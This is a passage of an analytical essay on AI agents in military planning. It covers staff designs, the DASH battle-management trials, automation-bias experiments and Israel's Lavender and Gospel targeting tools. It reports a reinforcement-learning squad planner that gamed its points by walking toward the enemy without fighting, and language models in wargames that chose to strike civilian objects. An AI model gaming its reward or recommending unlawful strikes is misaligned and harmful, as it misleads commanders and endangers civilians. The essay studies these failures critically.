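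The complaint predates current AI. Gabriel (2013), an Army major, was already looking for a new theory of the staff in *The Fall of the General Staff Model*. Some of the delay is useful, because officers with different expertise check each other's work, as Bryan Clark said of conventional planning groups.

### Three ways to combine people and agents

Jensen and Strohmeyer base each of their three designs on the work of a sociologist and illustrate all three with a unit preparing a defence.

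The Networked Staff, inspired by Bruno Latour, keeps the existing sections but shrinks each one and gives it an agent. The intelligence team and its agent work out what the enemy might do. Their results go straight to the agent for fires (artillery and missiles), which picks areas to strike and checks them against ammunition stocks. People in each section review what the agents infer before it reaches the commander, whose main role comes at the end. This design has the most human checking of the three, which Jensen and Strohmeyer worry would slow the flow of data. It is also vulnerable to broken links between agents.

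In the Relational Staff, which draws on the sociologist Harrison White, software replaces whole staff sections. A cluster of intelligence, fires and logistics agents, called a "netdom", runs a full planning cycle within seconds, and several clusters work in parallel. A human "switcher", probably the commander, might tell one cluster to hold the ground and wear the enemy down, and another to strike first. The switcher then compares the finished plans and chooses one, but no staff officer watches how the agents produce them. A commander without enough experience will ask the wrong questions. Skilled switchers would also be so few that China might try to blackmail or assassinate them.

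The Adaptive Staff, based on Andrew Abbott's work, has more people than the Relational Staff and fewer than the Networked Staff. Suppose the commander orders a defence along a ridge and a river. The staff drafts courses of action with a planning agent that draws on doctrine, history and lessons learned. Operations agents test the drafts against the unit's readiness, its supplies and the enemy's likely routes, then send corrections back. One feedback loop runs between people and agents, and another among the agents alone. The commander can steer the staff throughout and still makes the decision, but every plan remains open to revision.

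That last feature would be hard on the people who carry out the plan, because a battalion that needs three hours to reach a crossing cannot follow a plan that changes every ten minutes. Jensen and Strohmeyer see part of this problem and call for rules on when the feedback is good enough to act on. They also warn that commanders may struggle to trace how a recommendation arose. They do not say, for any of the designs, how long a person needs to review a plan that agents produced in seconds.

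"Adaptive" here means that the plans adjust. Heifetz used the word for people who change their habits. This design would also require that, because its officers would have to learn when to overrule a fast and usually competent planner.

### Language models as judges

To test the designs, the team loaded more than 200 texts on the three sociologists, the history of staffs, and American and Chinese doctrine into a platform made by Scale AI. The team then prompted ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to explain each theory, describe a staff built on it, list its strengths and weaknesses, and assess how it would perform against three Chinese campaigns. About ten officers discussed the output at each of three workshops in winter 2024. The language models gave each design 90 scores.

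| Chinese campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Firepower strike | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Reported overall average | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer write that the Adaptive Staff came first in every scenario, but in their figures the Relational Staff came first against a landing. The Adaptive Staff's overall score also looks wrong. It is given as 4.39, but the three scenario scores average 4.23, which would still be the highest of the three staffs. The other two staffs' overall scores match their averages.

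The larger difficulty is that no staff planned an operation in the test. Instead, three language models rated descriptions of staffs they had helped devise. The differences in scores are statistically significant, but that mostly shows that the models gave similar ratings when asked repeatedly. More runs would increase the significance without adding evidence about war. The models also did not score the existing staff, so the test cannot support the study's claim that smaller staffs produced more viable options faster than traditional ones.

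In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative" and mainly recommend several years of war games to test rival staff designs on the same scenarios, with outside evaluators and regular reports to Congress. This is good advice, but the games should include a conventional staff with the same AI tools, to separate the effect of the new structure from that of the software. The paper states that the Pentagon's AI office funded the study and that Strohmeyer is a director at Scale AI, so independent evaluators would be especially useful.

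The study also gives a good reason not to always prefer the fastest staff. In the first days of a blockade, restraint may matter more than speed, as it did when Soviet submarine commanders held back during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the human switchers of the Relational Staff an irreplaceable safeguard at that stage. They still choose the Adaptive Staff overall because they think it can limit escalation and then speed up once the situation is clear, but they don't say who would decide that it is clear.

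### Two million users

The Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models, in December 2025, mainly for office work. Reactions were mixed at first, and staff had many questions about how to use it in their jobs. The portal had 1.5 million users by June 2026 (Hale, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, 2026) and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026).

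Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quotes James Mazol, a senior research official, who said on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal. About half a million seemed to use it nearly every day. Only about 80,000 people in the department had been using generative AI when President Trump's second term began. Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from another official. The portal cannot have had more users in one week than in total since its launch, so Mazol may have been repeating the July total.

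By April, users had also built 100,000 agents. All these figures measure access and activity, not how many users can spot a wrong answer or how many agents anyone has tested. Those skills and tests matter more for an operational plan than for a travel claim, and the portal will not stay limited to office work. Mazol told the same conference that the department would put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks.

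### Specialists, schools and a new command

The Army created a career field for AI officers, 49B, on 31 October 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025), serving officers could apply between 5 January and 6 February 2026, and those selected would change specialism by 1 October and complete the transition the following year. The Army did not say how many officers it wanted. Selected officers receive graduate-level training and learn to build, deploy and maintain AI systems, according to the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025). Commanders will be able to ask these officers why a model failed, but the new career field will not train commanders to recognise when they should distrust a model.

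Other specialist programmes are small. Slayton's *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space* (2026) reported in October that the Army's first ten robotics technicians had graduated. Their job is to advise commanders on how best to use autonomous systems in operations, according to Fletcher's *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (2026). The Marine Corps chose seven people for AI fellowships in December 2025, according to its *2026.1 Artificial Intelligence Fellowship Selection Results* (2025).

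At the staff colleges, proposals and experiments outnumber reported changes, although the White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered an AI curriculum. Jensen ran experiments at Marine Corps University in which language models sped up staff estimates and suggested new options. He wants officers to learn how agents work and to build some themselves. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* proposes replacing "certificates of attendance" with tests of competence and tying promotions to mastery of AI tools. Tests would be an improvement, but Scale AI sells such tools and so has an interest in how the Pentagon defines mastery. An officer might direct several agents fluently and still accept a bad plan, so a useful test would include some bad plans for officers to catch.

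CSIS's *Building a Brain of the Army Through Professional Military Education* proposes training the Army's AI agents on data from classes, decision games and visits to old battlefields. Students could benefit from having to explain their decisions for the record, but schools might start choosing exercises for the data they yield.

The largest planned change is a new headquarters. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November with these deadlines:

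- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the forces, and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- 31 December 2026: confer with Congress on the command's legal powers.
- 7 January 2027: send the president a nominee for commander.
- 1 October 2027: begin initial operations.

Creating such a command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. The approved mission includes building affordable uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", but does not mention human judgement. The existing directive on autonomous weapons would still apply, but it leaves certifying operators to the services. If the new command gets the "service-like authorities" that Hegseth wants, someone will have to decide whether it certifies its own operators.

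### Commanding agents instead of using them

Posters in the Pentagon urge people to "use" AI. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) objects to the verb because people use tools but command subordinates. Nichols wants the Pentagon to organise agents into units under human commanders, qualify them on real tasks, run them on models that the units control, and leave the risk with the humans.

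His own experience comes from what he openly calls a hobby, run from a basement in Maryland. Since 2023 he has used six graphics cards and a stack of small computers to run dozens of agents, which follow a commander's intent to find underpriced AI hardware before scalpers do. They keep working when he is out of reach. The project shows that one patient person can learn to write intent that agents follow when a mistake costs the price of a graphics card and no enemy is feeding the agents false reports.

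Qualification by task is the stronger part of the proposal. Nichols cites results from METR, which measures AI capabilities. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours, but it failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An average score would hide this pattern, so he wants commanders to look at the record for each task.

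But the same pattern weakens the comparison with a human subordinate. A captain who can plan a river crossing can almost certainly read a map, so a commander can infer one skill from another. That inference is unsafe with an agent, so the commander needs a separate record of its performance on nearly every task it might do. Each record also has to be long, because an agent that succeeds only 70 per cent of the time will still pass six trials in a row about 12 per cent of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12).

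Running agents on models that the unit controls would help, because the models would not change without the unit's knowledge and an agent's record would stay valid. The unit would then have to maintain the models itself, and the open models it could run tend to be some months behind the best commercial ones. Those drawbacks are often acceptable for a task on which an agent has a long and good record.

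### Whether commanders will still learn to judge

Everything so far assumes a supply of commanders with good judgement. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that relying on AI will cut off that supply. The paper starts from *coup d'œil*, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters. Officers may have some talent for it, but they develop it by repeatedly making decisions under uncertainty. If software makes most of the preliminary decisions, they get less practice.

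They describe three ways this happens. One is automation bias, which they treat as a habit that grows with every accepted recommendation. Another is "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on similar models and nobody notices what those models miss. In the third, which they call "delegated infopolitik", a system's design contains political and ethical choices that commanders do not see. For example, a planning tool might count a day's delay as worse than losing a bridge that civilians need, because an engineer set the weights that way.

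The monoculture argument applies to the Relational Staff. If two clusters of agents run on the same language model, they may share its blind spots, so a commander who compares them may not get two independent opinions. A setting that makes one cluster's answers more varied will not fix this. GenAI.mil offers a small choice of models to a workforce of three million, so the problem could extend well beyond one headquarters.

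Smaller staffs would also give officers less practice. In a hypothetical headquarters with 40 planning posts, each held for two years, 200 officers would learn to plan over a decade. With ten posts, only 50 would, and they would spend much of their time reviewing what agents have written. Yet Jensen and Strohmeyer's designs need more experienced officers than today's staff does, people who can compare whole plans and take over when the network fails. Jensen and Strohmeyer concede part of this. If the old saying is right that plans are worthless but planning is priceless, using agents to write plans threatens the valuable part, the planning itself.

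Jensen and Strohmeyer see training as the answer. They think schools could teach with games now, just as officers learned from decision games and map exercises between the world wars. If AI software plays the enemy, students could get more practice, perhaps fighting four battles in the time they once needed for one. Jensen also expects staffs to spend the time they save on asking what could go wrong. But he admits that many users without training in AI and analytical reasoning let the model replace critical thinking.

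Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also see a role for the schools. They want commanders to keep written accounts of their reasoning, colleagues to challenge those accounts, and units to log signs of bias and be able to work without AI. Both sides therefore agree that exercises can help, and differ mainly over what officers should practise. Exercises in directing agents teach officers that skill, but to practise judgement, a student would have to write down an assessment and a plan before seeing the machine's version, then defend the differences.

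The evidence on either side is indirect. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. This is strong evidence that people defer to software when making a decision, but it doesn't show that the same people would decide worse a year later without the software. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 can't settle the question, because the Army had both relied on automation and cut the crews' training.

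The case for exercises has a similar gap. Jensen's experiments at Marine Corps University concern the speed and variety of planning, not whether the planners' own judgement improved. The experience of interwar officers shows that games can help form judgement in people who also do their daily staff work by hand. It does not show whether a few exercises a year can preserve that judgement in people who delegate the work.

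Staff colleges could test whether planning with AI agents weakens officers' ability to plan without them. Two groups of students would solve the same kind of problem without AI at the start and end of a year, and examiners would grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Between the tests, one group would plan with agents and the other mostly by hand. A third group could use agents but work unaided one day a week, to test whether regular practice preserves the skill. The colleges would do well to start soon, while they can still recruit officers who learned to plan without AI.

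## Experiments on how planners and officers use machine advice

The effect of AI on officers' judgement may take years to measure, but researchers can already test how people use a machine's advice. In April 2025, the US Air Force issued a doctrine note on AI and began a series of experiments in which battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign weapons during a fight, plan with and without AI. The Air Force has mostly published results on speed and the quality of plans. Political scientists have measured how often people follow wrong advice.

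### Planning sprints in Las Vegas

The Air Force calls the series the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each round, companies and a military coding team spend up to two weeks building software for one step of battle management, and battle managers try it on simulated problems.

| Round | Task | Humans alone | AI tools | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible and permissible | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions | Errors on par with humans |
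| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | About 16 minutes for 3 options | About 8 seconds for 10 options | Accuracy on par with humans, though one tool reached only 70% validity |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 48% workable for humans, 97% for the best tool |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how five coding teams worked with American and Canadian battle managers in the first round. The battle managers all played one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from that of the software by having half the crews start with the software. Henley works in public affairs for an Air Force wing involved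 in the experiments, so her accounts are official.

For the second round, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that machines produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* attributes the smaller figures in the table to Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs DASH. He added that some of the machines' options were unworkable, and gave the example of software that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

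Finding such mistakes takes time. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70 per cent are valid, about 90 per problem are not. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 6,000 would need almost 17 hours. In practice the software would have to rank the solutions and show the crew only a few, which raises Talbert's worry about options that the commander never sees. Even with Claude's smaller numbers, a crew that spent a minute checking each of ten options would need just over ten minutes. That is still faster than 16 minutes, but the gain is much smaller than the eight-second figure suggests.

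### The best tool against the average human

In the third round, six company teams and one military team worked with American, Canadian and British operators. Their tasks included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the scores of 48 and 97 per cent for plans that were "viable and tactically valid". She also quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the experiments, as saying the machines were up to 90 per cent faster. A 90 per cent cut from 19 minutes would leave about two minutes, which does not quite fit his other statement that the machines took less than one.

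The Air Force judged the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Neither account reports how many plans the percentages are based on or whether the judges knew which plans came from machines. The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical human performance, so the best human crew may have done much better than 48 per cent and the worst tool much worse than 97.

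Ohlund gave Breaking Defense other reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them unfamiliar problems. Most knew air operations but little about space, cyber or naval ones, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The data were unclassified stand-ins for the figures operators normally use. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, but the company behind the best tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the text into a form its software could use. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

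The organisers reported no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output). But they could not fully simulate weather, so people added events such as airfield closures by hand. The 97 per cent score is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described after the second round.

The scores also do not measure how many of the machine's bad plans the operators would have stopped. Recognising a bad plan can be easier than writing a good one, but an airman who has never worked with jammers can't reliably judge a jamming plan. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, was sceptical at first and came to trust the tools, while describing some of their output as "about 80% solutions". That trust sounds sensible, but to know whether it was, the Air Force would have to compare operators' trust in each tool with that tool's accuracy.

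In May 2026, the Air Force held a larger experiment, MASH, in which several tools worked together and Space Force personnel took part. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was continuing but that early trends again showed much faster decisions. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes another round in which a Space Force member led the crew and the rules of engagement changed during play, but she gives no figures for speed or errors.

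The experiments are based on a model that maps more than 50 command and control decisions and shows which ones people, computers or both should handle. This is close to a written allocation of judgement. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a human on the loop as someone who makes the final decisions after the computer has produced and ranked all the recommendations. Elsewhere, that person would count as in the loop, so a commander told that a tool keeps people "on the loop" should ask which meaning applies. Ohlund expects the experiments to help future leaders decide where to limit machines on moral grounds, and says that this work is unfinished.

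### A squad leader's plan in under six hours

DASH crews have a staff around them, while a squad or platoon leader may have a few hours to plan and little help. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute that connects a widely used mapping and planning application to a combat simulator. A leader could play back a plan before the mission or ask the software for a better one.

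The playback worked for one squad, which followed the route its leader had set. Such a playback could help a leader estimate how long a move will take and at what range shooting will start. But the simulated soldiers cannot take cover inside buildings, send scouts ahead or call for artillery, which could badly distort a casualty estimate for a fight in a village.

The search for better plans did much worse. Corbett used reinforcement learning, in which software starts with more or less random actions, receives points for good results and learns to repeat what scores well. A squad of about ten had to destroy an enemy squad of similar size in a digital copy of a training village in California. Corbett set a limit of six hours, roughly the planning time at this level, and used a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. Five versions of the training finished in 2.6 to 3.8 hours, but none reached the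 ratio of enemy killed to friendly losses required for success. In three of the five, neither side lost anyone.

Corbett thinks the training settled too early on a mediocre solution. The points he published suggest why this one was attractive. The squad earned 0.002 points for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy, and an attempt could last 5,000 steps. If the software made one decision per step, then:

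- getting closer throughout: 5,000 × 0.002 = 10 points
- killing all ten enemies: 5 + 10 × 0.45 = 9.5 points
- losing all ten soldiers: −5 − 10 × 0.50 = −10 points

A squad would score highest by approaching and then winning the fight. But it could still earn a good score by walking, without risking the loss of ten points in combat. The three versions that never fought averaged between 7.75 and 8.66 points, which fits this explanation.

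The point values also reflect a judgement that belongs to a commander. A friendly death subtracts slightly more points than an enemy death adds, and harm to villagers does not affect the score. A different mission would justify different values, so a squad leader who receives a finished plan would need to know which values produced it.

Corbett's next idea is to start the training from the leader's own plan and let the software improve it. Nobody has tested this with the system yet. Leaders would still plan for themselves, and so keep the practice that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear officers will lose, but the software may share the blind spots of the plan it starts from. Corbett also plans a study with real users of whether the tool saves them time and mental effort.

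### Who follows wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in military decisions. The participants were 9,000 civilian adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia, though the Chinese and Russian samples covered only people in cities. Participants had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from what the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

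People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those with the most experience. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introduction to AI could turn mild distrust into too much trust. Few people in the most experienced group were experts, however, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered both questions about how AI works.

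In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Everyone completed ten rounds, with a limit of ten or seven seconds. The analysis of errors used only the easier rounds, in which all the aircraft's features were at least partly visible.

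| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI advice was right, share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were clearly less likely to follow wrong advice. The last row, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat as a sign of distrust in algorithms, is harder to interpret. They counted 1,592 rounds for the public. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, the AI should have given any advice in about 1,560 rounds (702 × 5 × 4/9). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. Someone who started with the right answer and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice, so the true level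 of distrust is probably much lower than 44 per cent.

As reviewers, the cadets would stop fewer than 92 per cent of errors, even though they switched in only 8 per cent of cases, because a cadet who had already misidentified the aircraft had no need to switch. In practice rounds without a time limit, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time. If they did as well in the test, then out of 100 wrong recommendations, 23 would match a mistake the cadet had already made and about 8 more would change the cadet's mind, so the cadets would stop about 69. In the formula for wrongful approvals, d would be roughly 0.7. That figure is for an easy task in which the evidence needed to check the advice was on the screen, whereas the officer with a partner's recommendation at 2.47 a.m. had much less evidence to check it against.

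### Does training explain the cadets' results?

West Point teaches every cadet something about AI and about decisions in combat, and the cadets knew more about AI than the public sample. That knowledge may not explain why they showed less misplaced trust. When the researchers controlled for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex, the cadets still did better, and AI background made no detectable difference. Something else about them may matter more, such as military training in general, the academy's selection of students, or their expectation of doing this work one day. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, and all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries.

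Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause. An army could find out by teaching a randomly chosen half of a class to check machine advice, then testing everyone a few months later. Until someone runs this experiment, leaders have reason to try such training but not to relax other checks once their officers have completed it.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they said testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description carried no information about accuracy. This result should worry anyone who puts confidence scores on a targeting screen, because people who respond sensibly to honest test results will also respond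 to a label that is out of date, for instance after a supplier has retrained the model.

Evidence on serving officers mostly concerns what they say they would trust. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of an imaginary system to show which ones affect people's answers. The officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. In a commentary, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reported that service members questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a war against a major power. These officers are much closer to real commanders than cadets are, but a cautious survey answer may not predict how the same officer would respond to a machine's recommendation with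 only a minute to decide.

### What the advice may contain

A plan can be tactically sound and still unlawful. The published DASH scores include no separate figure for legality or civilian harm, so a commander cannot tell how the 97 per cent would fare in a legal review. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined legality and civilian harm by having language models choose actions in 90 simulated crises across three regions.

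All three models chose to strike civilian objects, which breaks the legal duty to distinguish them from military ones. Breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. Drinkall also scored the harm to civilians from the models' choices, and the average score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in later ones. A staff that tested a model only on the opening of a crisis could miss this increase.

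The third model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Meta released LLaMA-3.1 that July, and Google introduced Gemini-2.5 in March 2025. By December 2026 the three models were 21 to 31 months old, and far more capable models had replaced them. The breach rates are therefore weak evidence about current systems. Drinkall also tested the models off the shelf, with no military adaptation, and does not claim to predict how adapted ones would behave.

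Drinkall argues that choosing between models also means choosing how much legal and moral risk is acceptable. In the DASH round with the Space Force crew leader, the Air Force used a government-owned interface that lets it plug in competing companies' software. This protects it from dependence on one supplier, but replacing a planning tool could also change how much civilian harm the recommended plans involve. The person who approves the replacement should see a comparison of that harm alongside the figures for speed.

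### How far the results carry over to war

Some features of the trials made the humans look worse than they would in war. If the DASH operators had used their own networks and real data to solve familiar problems, more than 48 per cent of their plans would probably have been workable. Other features helped the machines, which worked from a fixed set of documents that people had prepared. The published accounts mention no enemy who tried to corrupt those documents. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund told Breaking Defense. That was an advantage in Las Vegas, but the software would also have retained a false radar position if an enemy had planted one.

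The effect of danger is harder to predict. Under fire, the Vincennes crew held on to a wrong identification, and tired people may accept a machine's answer because it ends the argument. Fear can also make people reject a machine's help. The War Zone describes tests by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off because he thought it would endanger him. Neither a classroom survey nor a simulated battle can show which reaction will be more common in a unit that has taken casualties.

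Failures in trials predict performance in war better than successes do. Software that fails to account for cloud in a simulation will make the same mistake over a real target until someone fixes it, and if a squad won't fight on a digital range, there is no reason to expect a good plan for a real village. A commander can therefore withhold a task from a machine on the basis of one poor trial. A good trial justifies a harder one, in which an opposing team is free to deceive the software and the judges do not know which plans are human.

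## Israel's use of AI target recommendations in Gaza

After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two software tools, Lavender and the Gospel, to help find people and buildings to strike in Gaza. Accounts differ on how carefully people checked the tools' recommendations. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that a check often took seconds, while the IDF says that a trained analyst examines every target independently.

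### What the two systems do

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) deals with buildings and other physical objects. IDF (2024), an official account last updated in October 2026, describes a tool that combines separate datasets and suggests which objects an analyst should investigate. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that it draws on estimates from many other algorithms. One of these searched satellite images for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets, and the tools cut a week of this work to 30 minutes. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, as saying that analysts had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the machine produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. According to Sylvia (2025), the IDF also used a system called Fire Factory in 2021 to plan airstrikes quickly.

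According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call, the Lavender software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Changing address often or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, and anyone above a threshold became a potential target. The IDF instead calls Lavender a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that an entry in it is not enough to make someone a target.

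*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) overstates how far the two sides agree on what the tools do, because a database that organises records is different from a model that predicts who is a militant. But neither tool fires a weapon, and even the campaign group Stop Killer Robots accepts that neither is an autonomous weapon.

### Twenty seconds or an independent examination

The officers said Lavender was at first only an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its names by hand and found that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. "B.", a senior officer, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, enough to check that it was a man, since the military wings have no women. That check could not catch what he called the most common error,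 in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Other software, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a targeted man entered his family home, and the air force bombed the house.

Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. B. said this was the peak, and that the number changed with the threshold for marking someone. The officers gave different accounts of the timing: one said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while another said the list grew to tens of thousands some weeks into the war. Their accounts may well differ because they held different posts. The article does not show how many of the 37,000 people the air force attacked.

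The IDF told Abraham that it had no such kill list and that an analyst must independently verify each target. In a statement quoted in International Business Times' *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it called some of the claims "baseless" and said others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives. The Cove takes this as a rejection of the figures, though the statement does not specify which claims are baseless. Schrader (2024) reports in *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets* that a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, said an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every target. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, says lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets the machine proposes.

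The IDF's official account gives no review times, error rates or counts of rejected suggestions to replace the disputed figures. It mostly describes what the rules require, while the officers describe what they did in the autumn of 2023. The officers also say the army itself waived the checks, which contradicts the IDF's account, so the two accounts can't be reconciled by assuming that units broke the rules.

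The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people and found that vetting a recommendation took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. The army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. Some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without any confirmation, and at certain times the only check was that the target was male. The IDF replied that its tools had made a human-led process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

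### What the reported figures would mean

The figures are contested, so the following calculations show only what would follow if they were right. At 20 seconds per name:

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours

The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If they had shared the list equally, each would have finished in 41 minutes. At three minutes per name, the work would take 1,850 hours in total, or about six hours each. At an hour per name, 300 people working 12-hour shifts would need about ten days, and 100 people a month.

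Those soldiers had other work, including reviewing the Gospel's suggestions, and the list kept changing. But the army could have taken longer over each name by striking more slowly, so a lack of staff does not by itself explain the 20-second checks. One officer who defended the practice said that it was not worth spending an analyst's time on a junior militant and that the army accepted the resulting mistakes.

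If a tenth of the names were wrong, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. The formula for wrongful approvals then gives the number who would remain on the list after review:

| Share of names that are wrong | Reviewers catch none | Reviewers catch half | Reviewers catch nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,700 | 1,850 | 370 |
| 5% | 1,850 | 925 | 185 |
| 1% | 370 | 185 | 37 |

The results range from 3,700 to 37. On the officers' account, the true figure would be near the top left, because checking a target's sex catches few errors when most of the people wrongly marked are men. Spending an hour reviewing the underlying intelligence might move the figure well to the right, but a longer review helps only if the reviewer has other evidence to consult. The Cove rightly argues that an army needs written procedures for such recommendations whichever figures are correct, but the figures still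 matter in deciding whether to fix the software or the review first.

The 10 per cent error rate is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error means the true rate could be about 7 to 14 per cent, or some 2,600 to 5,100 people. The sample was also checked for links to Hamas, which runs a government as well as an armed force. A source who worked with the data science team said the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A police officer whom the army had no right to attack could therefore count as a correct result.

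Lowering the threshold can also make an earlier error rate out of date. Suppose a sample drawn from the 20,000 people with the highest scores showed that 10 per cent were wrongly marked, and officers then lowered the threshold to add 17,000 more people, a quarter of them wrongly marked. The list would contain 2,000 + 4,250 = 6,250 errors, or 17 per cent, while the quoted rate stayed at 10 per cent. The army would have had to draw a new sample each time the threshold changed. The officers do not mention any repeat checks, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

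### Who made the decisions

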